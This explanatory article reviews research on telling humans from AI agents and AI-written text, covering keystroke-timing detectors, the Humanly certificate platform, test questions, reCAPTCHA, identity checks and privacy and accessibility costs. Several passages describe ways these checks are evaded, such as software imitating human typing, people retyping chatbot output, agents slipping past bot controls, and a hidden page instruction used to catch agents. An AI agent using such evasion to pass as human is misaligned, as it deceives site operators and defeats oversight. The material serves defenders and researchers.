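This shows that the check works against bots that don't try to seem human, as Aghaei Nia acknowledges. Both scripts already had the correct answers, so the experiment didn't test whether the questions stop anyone, and they seem unlikely to stop a language model, since a language model wrote them. Short answers are also a problem because they have few gaps between keystrokes. "Blue" has only three, which is very little for estimating a standard deviation, and "8", the answer to a sample question asking for the sum of 3 and 5, has none.

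### A trained detector against language models

Humanly, a writing platform from July 2026, collects much longer samples. Its editor records typing, deletions, pasting, use of the built-in AI assistant and each time the writer leaves the window. The platform can then issue a certificate with a replay of the session and a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered the protected parts. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw, who leaves out commas hoping to look human, could instead send a doubtful client a certificate.

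Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *HUMANLY*, tested whether the platform's detector could recognise an AI agent operating the editor. The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5. People and agents had up to 20 minutes to write a post of 1,000 to 2,000 characters for an academic discussion. The researchers also asked three language models to make the same judgement from records of the sessions.

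| Judge | People wrongly flagged | AI sessions caught | AUROC | Seconds per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanly's detector | 0% | 85% | 0.994 | 0.0024 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.9% | 90% | 0.965 | 11.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 60% | 0.838 | 12.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 15% | 0.563 | 3.4 |

AUROC is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen AI session a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, with 0.5 being chance. Unlike the two percentages before it, AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off the judge uses to flag a session.

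The percentages are imprecise because the test had only 17 usable human sessions and 20 AI ones. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly flagged one person and caught 18 agents, while Humanly flagged no people and caught 17 agents. With so few sessions, Humanly's true false positive rate could still be as high as about 16%.

Like the trained text classifiers, Humanly's detector had an advantage over the language models because it had learned from earlier typing sessions, while they received no labelled examples. Claude Opus 4.8 did remarkably well given that disadvantage. Humanly's clearest advantage is that it took a few thousandths of a second and didn't need to send the whole record to an outside company's model.

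### A person at the keyboard who didn't write the words

Typing data can show that a person typed a text but can't prove that the person composed it. Someone can read a chatbot's essay on a phone and type it into Humanly's editor, and the typing rhythm and typos will be human. Zhu and colleagues say that a certificate can't rule this out.

Condrey (2026), in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*, shows that a basic measure of timing reveals little about who composed a text. The measure is the ratio from the worked example, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. It averaged 99% both in 13,000 sessions in which people wrote freely and in 34 sessions in which people copied out AI-written essays. (Long pauses between sentences make it much higher than for a single word.) The ratio for simulated automatic typing was 15%, so a detector that relies on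 this ratio can easily distinguish a crude script from a person but misses a person who copies AI-written text.

Condrey also presents a proof that timing alone contains no information about whether the typist composed the text. But the proof assumes that people type a given text with the same rhythm whether they are composing or copying it, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Condrey concedes that the assumption isn't quite true. The two rhythms differed by 1.28 standard deviations in research with set phrases, and by only 0.14 in the essay data. Even the best possible guess based on this difference would be wrong about 26% of the time for the set phrases and 47% for the essays.

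Other researchers have had more success with copied text. *Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy at recognising answers that people had copied or paraphrased from AI. In *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (2025), software did significantly better than human judges, and both were worse at recognising paraphrased answers than copied ones. The Korean study did consider people typing out AI text, although Condrey says that earlier studies of this kind hadn't. Rajesh Kumar of Bucknell University worked on both of these papers, so a test by an unconnected group would be valuable.

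Part of the disagreement may be about which data to use. Condrey's argument covers only timing, whereas Kumar's team also examines insertions, deletions and revisions, according to a Bucknell news article (Ferlazzo, 2026). People who are composing tend to abandon phrases, reword them and go back to add something earlier in the text, while people who are copying mostly move forward and fix their typos. A corrected typo is therefore poor evidence of authorship, even when a detector records the correction as it happens. Rewording, such as changing "often" to "usually", is better evidence that someone was thinking about the sentence.

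Condrey is more hopeful about timing in a later paper, *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026). Its check for genuine composition used seven typing measures and data from 4,971 writers, and achieved an AUROC of 0.83. This means it would rank a non-genuine session above a genuine one about one time in six, which is too often to justify accusing a student of cheating.

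Condrey's first paper found that software can also defeat detectors by imitating human typing. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) confirmed this with newer detectors in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?*, but they still consider the timing between actions a useful signal for defenders.

### Questions, account history and proof of identity

An alternative is to question the writer. A teacher's software could interrupt a student during an essay and ask for a summary of the argument so far, which should be harder for someone who has only copied it. Condrey warns that such interruptions might make honest students write worse. Rilla and colleagues suggest asking questions that language models tend to get wrong. For example, they took a famous optical illusion in which two equal lines seem to differ in length and made one line shorter. The models they tried still answered that the lines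 were equal. They advise against excluding anyone on this basis alone, because some people fail such questions too and they expect newer models to get them right.

A website can also look at a visitor's history. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visitor a score from 0 to 1 based on behavior and past activity, without asking a question. Its scores didn't agree well with another of Rilla and colleagues' checks, an instruction in text that was invisible to people. Sixteen participants followed the hidden instruction, which suggests that software had read the page for them, but only two of the 16 had low reCAPTCHA scores. Aghaei Nia also objects to the tracking across websites that such scores require. Real people may have little history if they block tracking or have just opened an account.

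Proof of identity has much the same weakness as typing data. A passport can show who opened an account without showing who, or what, is answering the questions. Rilla and colleagues recruited their participants through Prolific, which advertises them as "100% human, ID-checked", and still saw 45% copying or pasting in the pilot. Supervised video interviews offer much more assurance, but they take up a researcher's time and require participants to show their faces and perhaps their homes.

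Bots could instead identify themselves. Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard, lets a bot attach a digital signature to its requests, but Wang and colleagues point out that it is voluntary. They also turned on the free bot controls of Cloudflare, a large internet security company, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identified itself.

Recording how people type creates a privacy risk. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) cites research linking typing rhythm to tiredness and early Parkinson's disease, and other work that recognised emotional states with 77% to 88% accuracy. The rhythm can also identify a person across documents. The paper proposes a cryptographic proof that a human wrote something, without revealing the typing data or who wrote it. Condrey's later system uses a simpler method, rounding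 times to the nearest 5 ms. That probably preserves much of the rhythm, since the gaps between a person's keystrokes differ by tens of milliseconds.

Even people who have agreed to the recording may dislike it. In Humanly's user study, 30 writers rated their experience at 3.73 out of 5 on questions about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety about being recorded. The 30 people who only inspected the evidence rated their side of the system at 4.36, but they answered different questions.

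Typing-based detection may harm disabled people most. Someone who dictates can produce a whole sentence without touching a key, which could look like pasted or automatic text. Word prediction has a similar effect, and a person who types with one finger or has a tremor may have an unusual rhythm. Wang and colleagues compared their agents with undergraduates, and Aghaei Nia tested only 15 volunteers, so their results are of little use for estimating how often such people would be mistaken for machines.

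The alternatives also exclude people. Rilla and colleagues note that blind participants may be unable to use instructions given as pictures, and that audio can exclude deaf people and those less fluent in the language. Webcam checks favor people with better equipment. A website that relies on any one of these tests will turn some real people away unless it offers them another way in.
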